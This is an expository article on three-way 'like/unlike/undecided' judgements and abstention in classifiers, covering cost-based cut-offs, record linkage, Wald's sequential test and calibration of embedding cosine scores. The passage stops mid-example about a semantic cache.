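# Like, unlike or undecided: three-way judgements and abstention in classifiers, refusal systems and evaluators

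## What do "like", "unlike" and "undecided" mean?

A three-way judgement answers a comparison with "like", "unlike" or "undecided". Many automated systems make comparisons that could be answered this way. A face-matching program compares two photographs, a spam filter compares a message with a category, and an automated grader compares a student's answer with a model answer. Such a system usually computes a similarity score, a number for how alike two items are or how well an item fits a category, and then turns that score into an answer.

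An imaginary program scores pairs of face photographs from 0 to 1. It labels a pair "like" if the score is at or above an upper cut-off of 0.8, and "unlike" if the score is at or below a lower cut-off of 0.3. Scores in between form the undecided band. A pair that scores 0.62 is therefore undecided. If the program's owner lowers the upper cut-off to 0.6, the same pair becomes "like", although the photographs have not changed.

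A program abstains when it gives neither definite answer. It defers when it passes the undecided case to another judge, human or machine, and it can abstain without deferring. A selective classifier is a classifier combined with a rule for when to abstain. Its coverage is the share of cases that get a definite answer, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If it gives a definite answer on 700 of 1,000 pairs and gets 35 of those wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 5%. Neither figure measures performance well alone, since a program that answers only one easy pair in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero.

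The calibration and ranking of the scores also matter. Calibrated scores are probabilities that match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the pairs that score 0.8 show the same person. Ranking is the order in which the scores place the pairs. Squaring every score doesn't change the ranking, but a score of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and falls into the undecided band.

The vocabulary varies by field, and "reject" can mean either abstaining or answering no. Machine-learning researchers call the ability to abstain a "reject option". The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates the study of this option to 1970. In the computer scientist Yiyu Yao's framework of "three-way decisions", "rejection" is the definite negative answer, and the middle region stands for deferral. Forensic examiners write "inconclusive", and some safety filters use the label "controversial".

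### Four reasons for a middle answer

The most common reason to leave a case undecided is weak evidence. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to classify, when a sharper one would settle the matter. The system may also have too little evidence about where the boundary between classes lies. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (Smits, 2026) addresses this problem in decision trees, which classify each item through a series of tests, such as whether a lump is wider than 12 millimetres. A finite set of training examples does not fix that threshold exactly. A threshold of 11 or 13 might have worked as well, so the result for a lump of 12.1 millimetres depends on which examples the tree happened to learn from. More examples would reduce this uncertainty, even without a new measurement of the lump.

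Competent judges may also disagree, even when each is quite sure and has seen all the evidence. Two people comparing the same pair of faces may reach opposite answers because one goes by the jaw and the other by the eyes, and a better photograph may not settle the disagreement.

Some cases fall between like and unlike. Bianchi and Burro (2023), in *The Perception of Similarity, Difference and Opposition*, showed people simple angular figures next to altered versions of them. People saw the figures as highly similar when only the size or only the orientation had changed. Figures with rounded corners and some other change were among the least similar. A cluster of figures, including those with only rounded corners, was moderately similar. Viewers could see both figures in full, so a middle answer here can be a correct description of the pair. However, the cluster is based on averages over many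 people, and an average can fall in the middle because some people judged the figures similar and others did not.

The last possibility is that the item resembles nothing the system knows, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a lorry. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as rejecting an item in a region where the label is ambiguous, and novelty rejection as rejecting one in a region with little or no training data.

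An undecided band may well fail to flag the lorry. If the classifier must divide a total probability of 1 between cat and dog, it can give the lorry 0.97 for dog, far outside the band. If it computes a separate similarity score for each category, the lorry may score low on both and be labelled "unlike" a cat and "unlike" a dog. Those labels are correct, but they don't indicate that the picture is strange. Detecting novel items requires another measure, such as their distance from all the training examples.

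### Photographs that divided their judges

The third class can consist of cases on which people disagree. Because no objective standard exists for whether two faces look alike, Hepting, Bin Amer and Yao (2017), in *Three-Way Analysis of Facial Similarity Judgments*, used participants' judgements to classify pairs of face photographs. A pair counted as similar if at least 60% of the participants judged it similar, and as dissimilar if at least 60% judged it dissimilar. The pairs with conflicting judgements formed a third class, "undecidable".

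Bin Amer's doctoral dissertation, *A Probabilistic Approach to Card Sort Analysis*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Twenty-five people sorted 356 photographs of men, half Caucasian and half First Nations, into as many piles as they liked. Two photographs in the same pile counted as "similar", and two in different piles as "dissimilar". Every participant therefore judged each of the 63,190 pairs, most of which no participant can have compared directly. A pair was classed as similar if it got 16 or more votes for "similar", dissimilar if it got 9 or fewer, and undecided if it got 10 to 15. These cut-offs are one person stricter than the 60% rule would be with 25 judges.

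A pair with 13 of 25 votes (52%) is undecided, even though the sorting gave no participant a way to express doubt. The score measures how the group split. A single judge who felt 52% sure would produce the same number for a different reason, and a system trained on the vote shares could not distinguish the two cases.

Even the split is hard to interpret, because some participants made very few piles and others very many. Someone who makes two equal piles has called about half of all pairs similar, while someone who makes twenty equal piles has called about one in twenty similar. Two people might see the faces in much the same way and still "disagree" on thousands of pairs because one sorts more finely. Bin Amer therefore estimated each participant's confidence from the size of their piles, hypothesising that people are surer two faces are similar when they put them together in a small pile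 than when they leave them in a large one. The undecided pairs most worth studying would then be those that some people confidently judged similar and others confidently judged dissimilar.

In a second experiment in the dissertation, each participant could give a middle answer. Forty-three people rated selected pairs of faces from 0 (similar) to 100 (dissimilar), with "undecided" at 50. Bin Amer reports that the results agreed with the card sort. A rating of 50 is still ambiguous, because the person may be unable to tell or may find the faces moderately alike.

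### Is "unlike" the reverse of "like"?

Using two cut-offs on one score assumes that difference is the inverse of similarity, so that a low enough score for "like" counts as evidence for "unlike". Much of the evidence supports this. Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, cite a 1972 experiment in which people rated pairs of lower-case letters for similarity and, independently, for difference. The two sets of ratings correlated at −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect inverse. Tversky and Gati found the same correlation in their own study of 21 pairs of countries. Bianchi and Burro, with their simple shapes, found −0.975 when people rated the figures and −0.982 when they chose between two.

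People can pick the same pair as both the more similar and the more different. Tversky and Gati built twenty sets, each with a pair of countries that their Israeli students knew well and a pair they knew less well. One group of 30 students chose the more similar pair in each set, and another 30 chose the more different pair. If "more different" simply meant "less similar", the percentages choosing the well-known pair would add up to 100. They averaged 59.1% for "more similar" and 54.4% for "more different", 113.5 in all. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) gives the example of East and West Germany, which 67% thought more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% thought more different. The effect held on average but not in every set. The sum fell below 100 in five of the twenty sets, and a majority chose the well-known pair on both questions in only six.

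Tversky's explanation is that people weigh shared features more heavily when someone asks them about similarity. In a simplified form of his "contrast model", where *common* is the total weight of the features two items share and *distinctive* the total weight of those that only one of them has,

similarity = θ × common − distinctive

difference = distinctive − λ × common

If θ and λ are equal, the second line is the first with its sign reversed. If θ is larger, one pair can score higher than another on both similarity and difference. For example, suppose a famous pair has 10 units of common features and 8 of distinctive features, and an obscure pair has 4 and 3. With θ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the famous pair scores 12 against 5 for similarity and 3 against 1 for difference.

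A second line of experiments compares the influence of relations and surface features. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1990), in *Similarity involving attributes and relations*, found that people tended to pick the option that shared a relation with the standard both as more similar to it and as more different from it. Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetry in similarity and difference judgments results from asymmetry in the complexity*, repeated the comparison with 184 undergraduates, using words as well as shapes. For the standard pair thorn and rose, for example, one option was finger and hand, which has the same part-whole relation, and the other was shrub and bush, which are also garden plants. Across such trials, participants chose the option with the matching relation as more similar 61% of the time and as more different 62% of the time.

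Ichien and colleagues propose that this happens because people understand "different" as "not the same", and the extra step of negation leaves less capacity for working out relations. Results from other trials, which had a clear right answer, fit this explanation. When the answer depended on a relation, participants who judged similarity were right 81% of the time, while those who judged difference were right 69% of the time. When surface features were enough, both groups scored 84%.

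These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlations. Over a wide range of pairs, one judgement falls as the other rises, and for simple shapes a single scale loses little. The reversals appear when the pairs differ in how much there is to compare, or when relations and surface features conflict. A single score does not show how much there is to compare. With θ = 1, a pair with 10 units of common and 10 of distinctive features scores 0, and so does a pair with 1 of each. Both could fall in the middle of an undecided band, the first because it has many features of both kinds and the second because it has very few of either.

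A program that measures similarity as closeness in a geometric space treats difference as the opposite of similarity, because it can only represent difference as large distance. The human judgements its owner tests it against may not follow this pattern, particularly if the owner asked some people "are these alike?" and others "do these differ?".

### One threshold or two cut-offs

The usual machine-learning rule looks simpler than a pair of cut-offs. *Classification with Reject Option* describes a system that accepts the classifier's most probable class only if its probability reaches a single threshold, t, and otherwise abstains. Raising t makes the system abstain more often, and the designer has to balance the share of rejected cases against the error rate among the rest.

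On a yes-or-no question, this rule amounts to two cut-offs on p, the probability of "like". Since "unlike" has probability 1 − p, the larger of the two probabilities reaches t only when p is at least t ("like") or at most 1 − t ("unlike"). Values of p between 1 − t and t are undecided. With t = 0.9, this undecided band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The band exists only when t is above 0.5, and it is always centred on 0.5.

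Setting the two cut-offs independently removes that symmetry. The operator of a security gate might accept "like" only at 0.95 or above but "unlike" at anything up to 0.3, because admitting a stranger does more harm than turning away an employee. No single t gives that band, since an upper cut-off of 0.95 would force the lower one down to 0.05. Decision theory covers how to set the two numbers from the harm each error does.

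The single threshold t also works only if the scores are probabilities. If a raw similarity score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability, 0.5 has no special meaning and 1 − t is an arbitrary point on the scale. Two cut-offs can instead be chosen from the data. With three or more classes, the rule with t still works, but the undecided cases no longer form a band on a single line.

### Withholding an answer and qualifying it

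A system can abstain on a case in the band, which means withholding the answer, or it can give an answer and mark it as uncertain. Smits's decision trees do the latter ("we never withhold a prediction; we qualify it"). Each question's threshold has a zone around it that extends equally far on either side. For an item inside the zone, the tree follows both branches, blends their predictions according to the item's distance from the threshold, and flags the result.

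Whether a system flags an answer or withholds it affects how the case is scored. A flagged answer is still an answer, so it counts as an error if it is wrong and the user acts on it. If the system withholds the answer, the case lowers coverage instead, and someone else has to decide.

How much accuracy a system would gain by withholding its flagged answers depends on how bad those answers are. If D is the accuracy of the unflagged answers, U is that of the flagged ones and q is the share of cases flagged, then overall accuracy is (1 − q)D + qU, and the accuracy of the unflagged answers is higher by q(D − U). In Smits's tests on 71 public datasets, D − U was only about 0.10, or ten percentage points, for the most efficient of five ways to set the width of the zone. A system that withheld all the flagged answers would therefore have withheld many correct ones. On a set of mammography cases,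 another of the five methods flagged 10.8% of the cases, and accuracy on the remainder improved by 0.71%.

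## Where should the two cut-offs lie?

Withholding an answer is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would have done more harm than the abstentions do. The most direct way to set the cut-offs is therefore to assign a loss to every outcome and give each case the answer with the lowest expected loss. Statisticians have also derived cut-offs from limits on error rates and from the option of gathering more evidence before answering.

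### One cost for every error

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a form of this rule in which the classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose that every error has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a loss of d. If the most probable answer has probability p of being right, its expected loss is 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain when p is below 1 − d. The single threshold t is therefore 1 − d. If the loss from an abstention is a tenth of the loss from an error, t is 0.9. On a yes-or-no question, a band exists only when t is above 0.5, so d must be below 0.5.

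Chow's rule also abstains on as few cases as possible for any given error rate, because it rejects the cases most likely to be wrong. Chow showed that the error rate follows directly from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. If an operator raises t from 0.90 to 0.91, each newly rejected case had a 9% to 10% chance of being wrong. If these cases make up 2% of the total, rejecting them removes errors on about 0.19% of the total. Adding up these steps from a threshold of 1 downwards gives the error rate at any threshold without anyone checking an answer, though the result is only as accurate as the probabilities.

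### A cost for each outcome

The rule assigns the same cost to every error, so it cannot count admitting a stranger as worse than turning away an employee. Yao's three-way decisions allow the two errors to have different costs. They grew out of rough set theory, which sorts items into groups with identical descriptions. The original theory accepts a group only if all its members belong to the category and rejects it only if none do. A group of 20 pairs in which 19 are alike therefore falls into the "boundary region". Probabilistic versions treat the share, here 0.95, as the probability that a pair in the group is alike, and compare it with two cut-offs. In 1990 Yao and two colleagues derived these cut-offs from costs in a model they called the decision-theoretic rough set model.

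The derivation uses six costs, one for each answer in each of two possible states of the world:

| Answer | Cost if the items are alike | Cost if they are not alike |
|---|---|---|
| like | L₁ | L₀ |
| undecided | D₁ | D₀ |
| unlike | U₁ | U₀ |

In each column, the right answer should cost no more than "undecided", and "undecided" should cost less than the wrong answer. If p is the probability that the items are alike, the expected costs are

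like: pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀

undecided: pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀

unlike: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₀

"Like" is at least as cheap as "undecided" when p(D₁ − L₁) is at least (1 − p)(L₀ − D₀). The left side is what a correct "like" saves, weighted by its probability, and the right side is the extra cost of a false one, weighted likewise. Solving for p gives the upper cut-off, and the same comparison between "unlike" and "undecided" gives the lower one:

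upper cut-off = (L₀ − D₀) / [(L₀ − D₀) + (D₁ − L₁)]

lower cut-off = (D₀ − U₀) / [(D₀ − U₀) + (U₁ − D₁)]

Suppose that a false "like" carries a loss of 10, a false "unlike" a loss of 4, an undecided answer a loss of 1 and a correct answer no loss. The upper cut-off is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90 and the lower one is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. At p = 0.6, the expected loss is 4 for "like" and 2.4 for "unlike", so the system does better to abstain, with a loss of 1. At p = 0.95, the expected loss for "like" is only 0.5, and at p = 0.1 the expected loss for "unlike" is 0.4. Doubling all the losses would not change the cut-offs, since only the ratios matter.

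The band narrows as the penalty for an undecided answer rises. If that penalty is d, the upper cut-off in this example is 1 − d/10 and the lower one is d/4. At d = 2 they lie at 0.80 and 0.50, and they meet at 0.714 when d reaches 20/7 (about 2.86). At p = 0.714, "like" and "unlike" both have an expected penalty of 2.86, and at any other p one of them has an expected penalty below that. Once d is 2.86 or more, the system therefore gains nothing by abstaining and needs only a single cut-off at 0.714.

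The loss from an undecided answer depends on what happens next. If the system defers to a human reviewer, the loss includes the reviewer's time and mistakes. If the reviewer's time counts as 0.5 per pair, and the reviewer misjudges 5% of alike pairs and 5% of unlike pairs, the expected loss from an undecided answer is 0.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7 when the items are alike and 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0 when they are not. The cut-offs then move to 0.93 and 0.23. If nobody takes over, the loss comes from having no answer. For an employee outside a locked gate, that loss may be nearly as high as the loss from a false "unlike".

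### Limits on each kind of error

An organisation may find it hard to say how many missed matches are as bad as one wrongly merged medical record, but easier to say how many errors of each kind it will tolerate. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) derives cut-offs from such limits for the task of finding records in two files that describe the same person. Its rule labels each pair of records "link" (like), "possible link" (undecided) or "non-link" (unlike).

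The user sets one limit on the share of unmatched pairs that the rule may link, and another on the share of matched pairs that it may declare non-links. Among the rules that respect both limits, the optimal one leaves the fewest pairs undecided. Fellegi and Sunter chose this criterion because undecided pairs require expensive manual work.

The rule uses the likelihood ratio m/u, where m is the probability of a given result of comparing two records, such as "same surname, different birth date", among matched pairs, and u is its probability among unmatched pairs. A high ratio favours a match. The user ranks all possible results by m/u and declares links from the top down until their u values add up to the limit on false links. The user then declares non-links from the bottom up until their m values add up to the limit on false non-links. The remaining results are possible links. If a limit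 falls partway through a result, the rule randomises the decision for pairs with that result, in the proportion that meets the limit exactly.

Each result that the user declares a link uses up some of the permitted false links (u) and settles some of the matched pairs (m). Taking the results with the highest m/u first therefore settles the most matched pairs for the false links permitted.

As a small example, suppose that surnames agree in 95% of matched pairs and 1% of unmatched pairs, and that birth dates agree in 90% of matched pairs and 0.01% of unmatched pairs. If the two fields are independent within each group, the probabilities multiply. With limits of 0.0001 on false links and 0.005 on false non-links, the rule gives these answers:

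| Result of the comparison | m | u | m/u | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 0.855 | 0.000001 | 855,000 | link |
| Only the birth date agrees | 0.045 | 0.000099 | 455 | link |
| Only the surname agrees | 0.095 | 0.009999 | 9.5 | possible link |
| Neither agrees | 0.005 | 0.989901 | 0.005 | non-link |

Pairs that share only a surname remain undecided. If the user tolerated false non-links for 10% of matched pairs, these pairs would also become non-links, and no pairs would be left undecided.

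Independence also lets the user give each field its own weight, the logarithm of its m/u, and add the weights. In Fellegi and Sunter's formulas, agreement on a rare surname has a larger weight than agreement on a common one. If a fraction f of people have a surname, two records of the same person both show it with probability of about f, and two records of different people with probability of about f². The ratio is therefore about 1/f, which is 100 for a surname that one person in 100 has and 10,000 for one that one in 10,000 has. A missing surname has a weight of zero.

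Real files are too large to compare every pair. Two files of 100,000 records each produce ten billion pairs, so users compare only records in the same block, such as those with similar-sounding surnames. They automatically treat all other pairs as non-links. This lowers the rate of false links but raises the rate of missed matches, so the user has to adjust the cut-offs to stay within the limits.

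The limits apply to matched and unmatched pairs separately, so the rule does not depend on how common matches are. Fellegi and Sunter note that it would if one minimised the overall error rate or a general loss instead. When matches are rare, a strict limit on false links can still leave a substantial share of the links wrong. If two files list the same 1,000 people, they produce a million pairs, of which only 1,000 match. With the limit of one false link per 10,000 unmatched pairs in the example above, the rule would link 900 of the matches and about 100 unmatched pairs, so about a tenth of the links would be wrong.

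Most of those errors come from pairs that agree only on the birth date. These pairs comprise 45 matches and about 99 non-matches, so the probability of a match is 31%. With the cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.25 from the cost example, such a pair would be "undecided". Pairs that share only a surname, of which fewer than 1% match, would be "unlike". The two methods therefore classify the same evidence differently, because a likelihood ratio must be multiplied by the prior odds, here 1 to 999, before it can be converted to a probability.

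Costs can still influence the choice of limits. Fellegi and Sunter suggest setting the limits to minimise the expected loss from errors and undecided pairs. In Yao's approach, according to the University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, costs determine the cut-offs, which represent the tolerated levels of incorrect acceptance and rejection. An upper cut-off of 0.90 means accepting up to a 10% chance of error in any single "like".

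### Taking another observation

Sometimes a system can get more evidence about an undecided case. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in which the middle answer means "take another observation". His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes how the investigator chooses the risks of the two wrong decisions and keeps collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough.

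Wald's test also uses a likelihood ratio. It starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by that observation's m/u. Let a be the tolerated probability of a false "like" and b that of a false "unlike". After each observation, the rule is:

- answer "like" if the ratio is at least (1 − b)/a
- answer "unlike" if the ratio is at most b/(1 − a)
- otherwise, take another observation

With the upper boundary at (1 − b)/a, any series of observations that ends in "like" is at least (1 − b)/a times as probable when the items are alike as when they are not. So if the test answers "like" in a fraction 1 − b of the cases that are alike, it can do so in at most a fraction a of the others. The same argument gives the lower boundary. The limits hold only approximately, because the ratio usually overshoots a boundary instead of landing on it.

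For example, a security gate might photograph a visitor repeatedly and compare each photograph with an employee's. A photograph matches 80% of the time if the visitor is the employee and 30% of the time otherwise. A match multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the boundaries are 95 and 0.05. Five matches in a row bring the ratio to 135, so the gate opens. Three mismatches in a row bring it to 0.02, so the gate stays shut. After two matches and a mismatch the ratio is 2, so the gate takes another photograph.

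The gate would need about nine photographs on average for the employee and six for a stranger, while a test with a fixed number would need 14 to stay within the same limits. This saving is the method's main attraction. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, of all tests with the same power, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

The middle answer in this test covers a lack of evidence but not a case that lies between the two hypotheses. If the visitor is the employee's brother and his photographs match 56% of the time, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test runs longer than usual and then gives a definite answer more or less by chance, with roughly a 40% probability of "like".

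Further observations also take money and time. Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, builds on Wald's idea and takes both into account. In his scheme, a case passes through a series of stages with increasingly detailed information. For example, a doctor may treat some patients at once, send others home and order tests for the rest. Every stage allows all three answers except the last, which allows only the two definite ones. Yao suggests setting the upper cut-off higher and the lower one lower at the early stages, when the information is coarse and more detail is still to come.

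Early stages lower the processing cost only if they settle enough cases. If a quick check costs 1 and a full check costs 10, running the full check on 1,000 cases costs 10,000. If the quick check settles 700 of them, the total falls to 1,000 + 300 × 10 = 4,000. If it settles only 50, the total rises to 10,500. In general, the share of cases the quick check settles must exceed its cost divided by that of the full check, here 10%. Yao's total cost combines the processing cost with the cost of errors, so the quick check's mistakes also count against it.

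### Cut-offs without stated costs

Some researchers derive cut-offs without using costs or error limits. Witold Pedrycz's "shadowed sets" start from a fuzzy set, in which each item has a membership grade between 0 and 1. Grades at or above the upper cut-off become 1, and those at or below the lower cut-off become 0. The items in between form the "shadow", and their grade becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1. *Decision-theoretic rough sets-based three-way approximations of interval-valued fuzzy sets* (2014) gives the definition with two separate cut-offs. A common version sets them symmetrically at c and 1 − c.

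Pedrycz chooses the cut-offs, c and 1 − c, so that the total change in the grades is as close as possible to the size of the shadow. This balances the uncertainty removed by raising and lowering grades against the uncertainty added by the shadow. If the grades are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the changes total c² and the shadow has size 1 − 2c. The two are equal at c = 0.414, so the cut-offs lie at 0.414 and 0.586.

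Yang, Xiaodiao and colleagues (2024) use the symmetric version in a classifier, described in *A robust three-way classifier with shadowed granular-balls based on justifiable granularity*. They cover the training data with "granular balls", clusters of neighbouring examples, and divide each ball into a core where the class is definite, a region where it is uncertain and an outer region that has little importance. They set the boundaries by minimising a measure of uncertainty. They report that the classifier outperformed almost all of the methods they compared it with on 12 public datasets.

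In game-theoretic rough sets, the solution of a game between criteria, such as accuracy and coverage, determines the two cut-offs. Each criterion is a player with possible moves, such as lowering the upper cut-off by 0.05, and its payoff is the resulting accuracy or coverage.

Boffa and Ciucci (2023), in *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions*, base three-way decisions on ordinary phrases. In their example, a city wants to add morning buses in areas where an "extremely big" share of the university's students use them. A formula converts each share into a degree of being "extremely big". The city adds buses if the degree is at least 0.6, does not if it is at most 0.3, and postpones the decision otherwise. Because the formula is steep, these cut-offs correspond to shares of about 95% and 93%, which leaves an undecided band only about two percentage points wide.

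The objection to all of these methods is that they set the costs of errors implicitly. When the score is a probability, one can find those costs by running the cost derivation backwards. If a correct answer costs 0 and an undecided one costs 1, an upper cut-off is optimal when a false "like" costs 1/(1 − upper cut-off), and a lower cut-off is optimal when a false "unlike" costs 1/(lower cut-off). Nobody chose the cost ratios implied by the cut-offs in the earlier examples. Pedrycz's 0.414 and 0.586 would be right if both errors cost 2.4 times as much as an undecided answer. The cut-offs in the bus example would be right if wrongly classing a student as a bus user cost 20 times as much as postponing the decision, and the opposite mistake cost only 7% more than postponing.

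The hidden choice can contradict a method's purpose. Yang and colleagues motivate their classifier with the diagnosis of liver tumours, where a forced classification may have serious consequences. Symmetric cut-offs on a probability imply that missing a malignant tumour is just as bad as calling a benign one malignant. In the game, a payoff based on plain accuracy implies the same, and the result also depends on which criteria and moves the designer chooses.

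Defenders of these methods can correctly reply that a membership grade is not a probability, so its cut-offs cannot be converted into judgements of how bad each error is. But the system's owner then cannot tell what errors the cut-offs will produce. A better argument for these methods is that people often do not know how bad each error is, or cannot agree. Even then, a rough range helps. If the parties agree only that a false "like" is between 5 and 20 times as bad as an undecided answer, the upper cut-off should lie between 0.80 and 0.95, and they can see which cases their disagreement affects.

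### The probabilities behind the cut-offs

The derivations from costs, error limits and further evidence all assume that the probability or likelihood ratio is correct. In the cost example, a pair with a stated probability of 0.92 gets the answer "like". If only 80% of such pairs are alike, that answer costs 2 on average, twice as much as abstaining. An error in the probability matters only if it moves a case across a cut-off. For example, a pair at 0.7 that should be at 0.6 is undecided either way.

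In record linkage, the independence assumption can fail. If the 1,000 people in the two files include ten pairs of twins with the same surname, the twins produce 20 unmatched pairs that agree on both surname and birth date, but multiplying the probabilities gives an expected count of only one among the million pairs. Fellegi and Sunter expected linkage to be "quite robust" to such failures when the files contain enough identifying information, and a first name would separate most twins.

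Wald's test has the same weakness when observations repeat each other. Five photographs taken in the same second may carry little more evidence than one. In that case the combined ratio should be near 2.67, but multiplying the five ratios as if they were independent gives 135, and the gate opens.

Fellegi and Sunter point out that any increasing function of m/u would work as well as the ratio itself. The error-limit rule therefore needs only a score that ranks pairs in the right order, provided that the user knows the error rates at each possible cut-off, for instance from test data. Yao's formulas, however, need the probability itself, which a raw similarity score may not supply. Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. If they contain estimation errors, it no longer guarantees the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and a separate threshold for each class can do better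 than a single t.

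## Can a similarity score be read against fixed cut-offs?

Yao's formulas need a probability, but most programs that compare texts compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text, and an encoder is the neural network that computes it. One can picture each embedding as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

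cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

This formula doesn't relate a value such as 0.8 to a probability, but many programs use a fixed cut-off anyway. For example, a semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them when a new question is similar enough to an old one, to avoid running the model again. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) describes a cache with a cut-off of 0.8. Its developers tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 on a validation set and found that lower cut-offs produced irrelevant matches, while higher ones led to many more calls to the model. At 0.8, the cache found a match for up to 68.8%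 of questions, and more than 97% of the matches were correct. These figures are for one encoder and one set of questions.

### One cut-off and six encoders

Trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0, with a typical deviation of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in 768 dimensions.

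The training method affects how high an encoder's similarity scores are. An encoder often learns by picking out a text's true partner from a group of texts. The training procedure divides each cosine similarity by a constant called the temperature before comparing them. For the encoder E5 this constant is 0.01, so if the true partner leads another text by 0.05, the lead becomes 5, which gives odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The encoder can therefore do well in training even if all its scores are close together near the top of the scale.

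Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the effect on six common encoders. The test used sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, which people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1. The encoders ranked the 1,379 test pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.813 to 0.864. However, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had a mean human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another.

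In the table, each encoder labels a pair "like" if the cosine is 0.8 or more. Precision is the share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8. The last column gives the precision at 0.8 after the correction described below.

| Encoder | Pairs labelled "like" | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
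| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

People rated 24.5% of all pairs 0.8 or higher. Multiplying the first two percentages for gte-base also gives 24.5%, so it found nearly all of these pairs, along with more than twice as many others. The same calculation for all-mpnet gives 12.8%, so it missed almost half of them. A cut-off of 0.8 is therefore lax for gte-base and strict for all-mpnet. A cut-off of 0.3 would probably be useless with e5-base or gte-base, since pairs that people rated about 0.2 had cosines near 0.8.

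### Converting cosines into human ratings

Tacheny's correction leaves the encoders unchanged and converts their scores. For each encoder, an increasing function turns the cosine s into an estimate of the human rating. The simplest of the three functions in the study is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which one can write as

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − c)))

Here c is the cosine that converts to 0.5, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. Tacheny chose a and c to minimise the squared differences between the calibrated scores and the human ratings on 5,749 separate pairs.

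For example, suppose a crowded encoder has a = 20 and c = 0.87, while a less crowded one has a = 7 and c = 0.635. A cosine of 0.8 then converts to 0.20 for the first encoder and 0.76 for the second. To get a calibrated cut-off of 0.8, the owner would set the raw cut-off at 0.94 for the first and 0.83 for the second.

On the test pairs, a calibrated cut-off of 0.8 gave every encoder a precision between 78.9% and 85.9%, whichever of the three functions Tacheny used. Calibration reduced the average gap between scores and human ratings from as much as 0.359 to at most 0.039.

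A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the sigmoid's calibrated score has a maximum below 1. No test pair reached 0.9, so an upper cut-off of 0.9 would never have produced the answer "like". The other two functions, beta calibration and isotonic regression, can reach higher values.

A calibrated score also differs from the probability that a pair is alike. Suppose "like" means a rating of at least 0.8, and a group of pairs has a calibrated score of 0.6. If every pair has a rating of 0.6, none are alike. If 60% have a rating of 1 and the rest have a rating of 0, 60% are alike. The cost formulas would give very different results for these two groups. Tacheny makes the same point about caches, where the score estimates a mean human rating and not the chance that a stored answer is correct.

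### Ratings collected under other instructions

Tacheny then applied the same functions, without refitting them, to two datasets in which people had judged how related pairs of sentences were. In SICK-R, raters scored 9,927 pairs from 1 to 5. In STR-2022, raters repeatedly picked the most and least related of four pairs, and the scores for the 5,231 pairs in the test came from those choices.

The calibrated scores were now too low for every encoder, with an average gap of 0.064 to 0.111 on SICK-R and 0.079 to 0.140 on STR-2022. For the three least crowded encoders, the raw cosines were closer to the human ratings than the calibrated scores were. But the encoders remained comparable with one another. On SICK-R, the mean difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.169 to 0.078 or less.

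One possible reason is that two sentences can be related without meaning the same thing. "The dog is asleep" and "the dog is barking" are closely related but not very similar. Tacheny could not confirm this explanation, because the sentences changed along with the instructions.

The mismatch was largest in the middle of the scale and almost disappeared near 0.8. In a system with two cut-offs, an upper one near 0.8 might still work after a change in what the raters were judging, but a lower one around 0.3 or 0.4 probably would not, so the undecided band would cover different cases from the ones the system's owner intended.

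### When an unlike pair scores higher

Calibrating similarity scores with an increasing function cannot fix errors in ranking, because it never reverses the order of two pairs. Any cut-off on the calibrated scale therefore accepts the same pairs as some cut-off on the original scale.

Suppose that a cache has stored the answer to "Which trains run from Leeds to York on Saturday morning?" Two new questions arrive:

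- "Saturday morning rail services, Leeds to York?" needs the same answer and has a cosine of 0.91 with the stored question.
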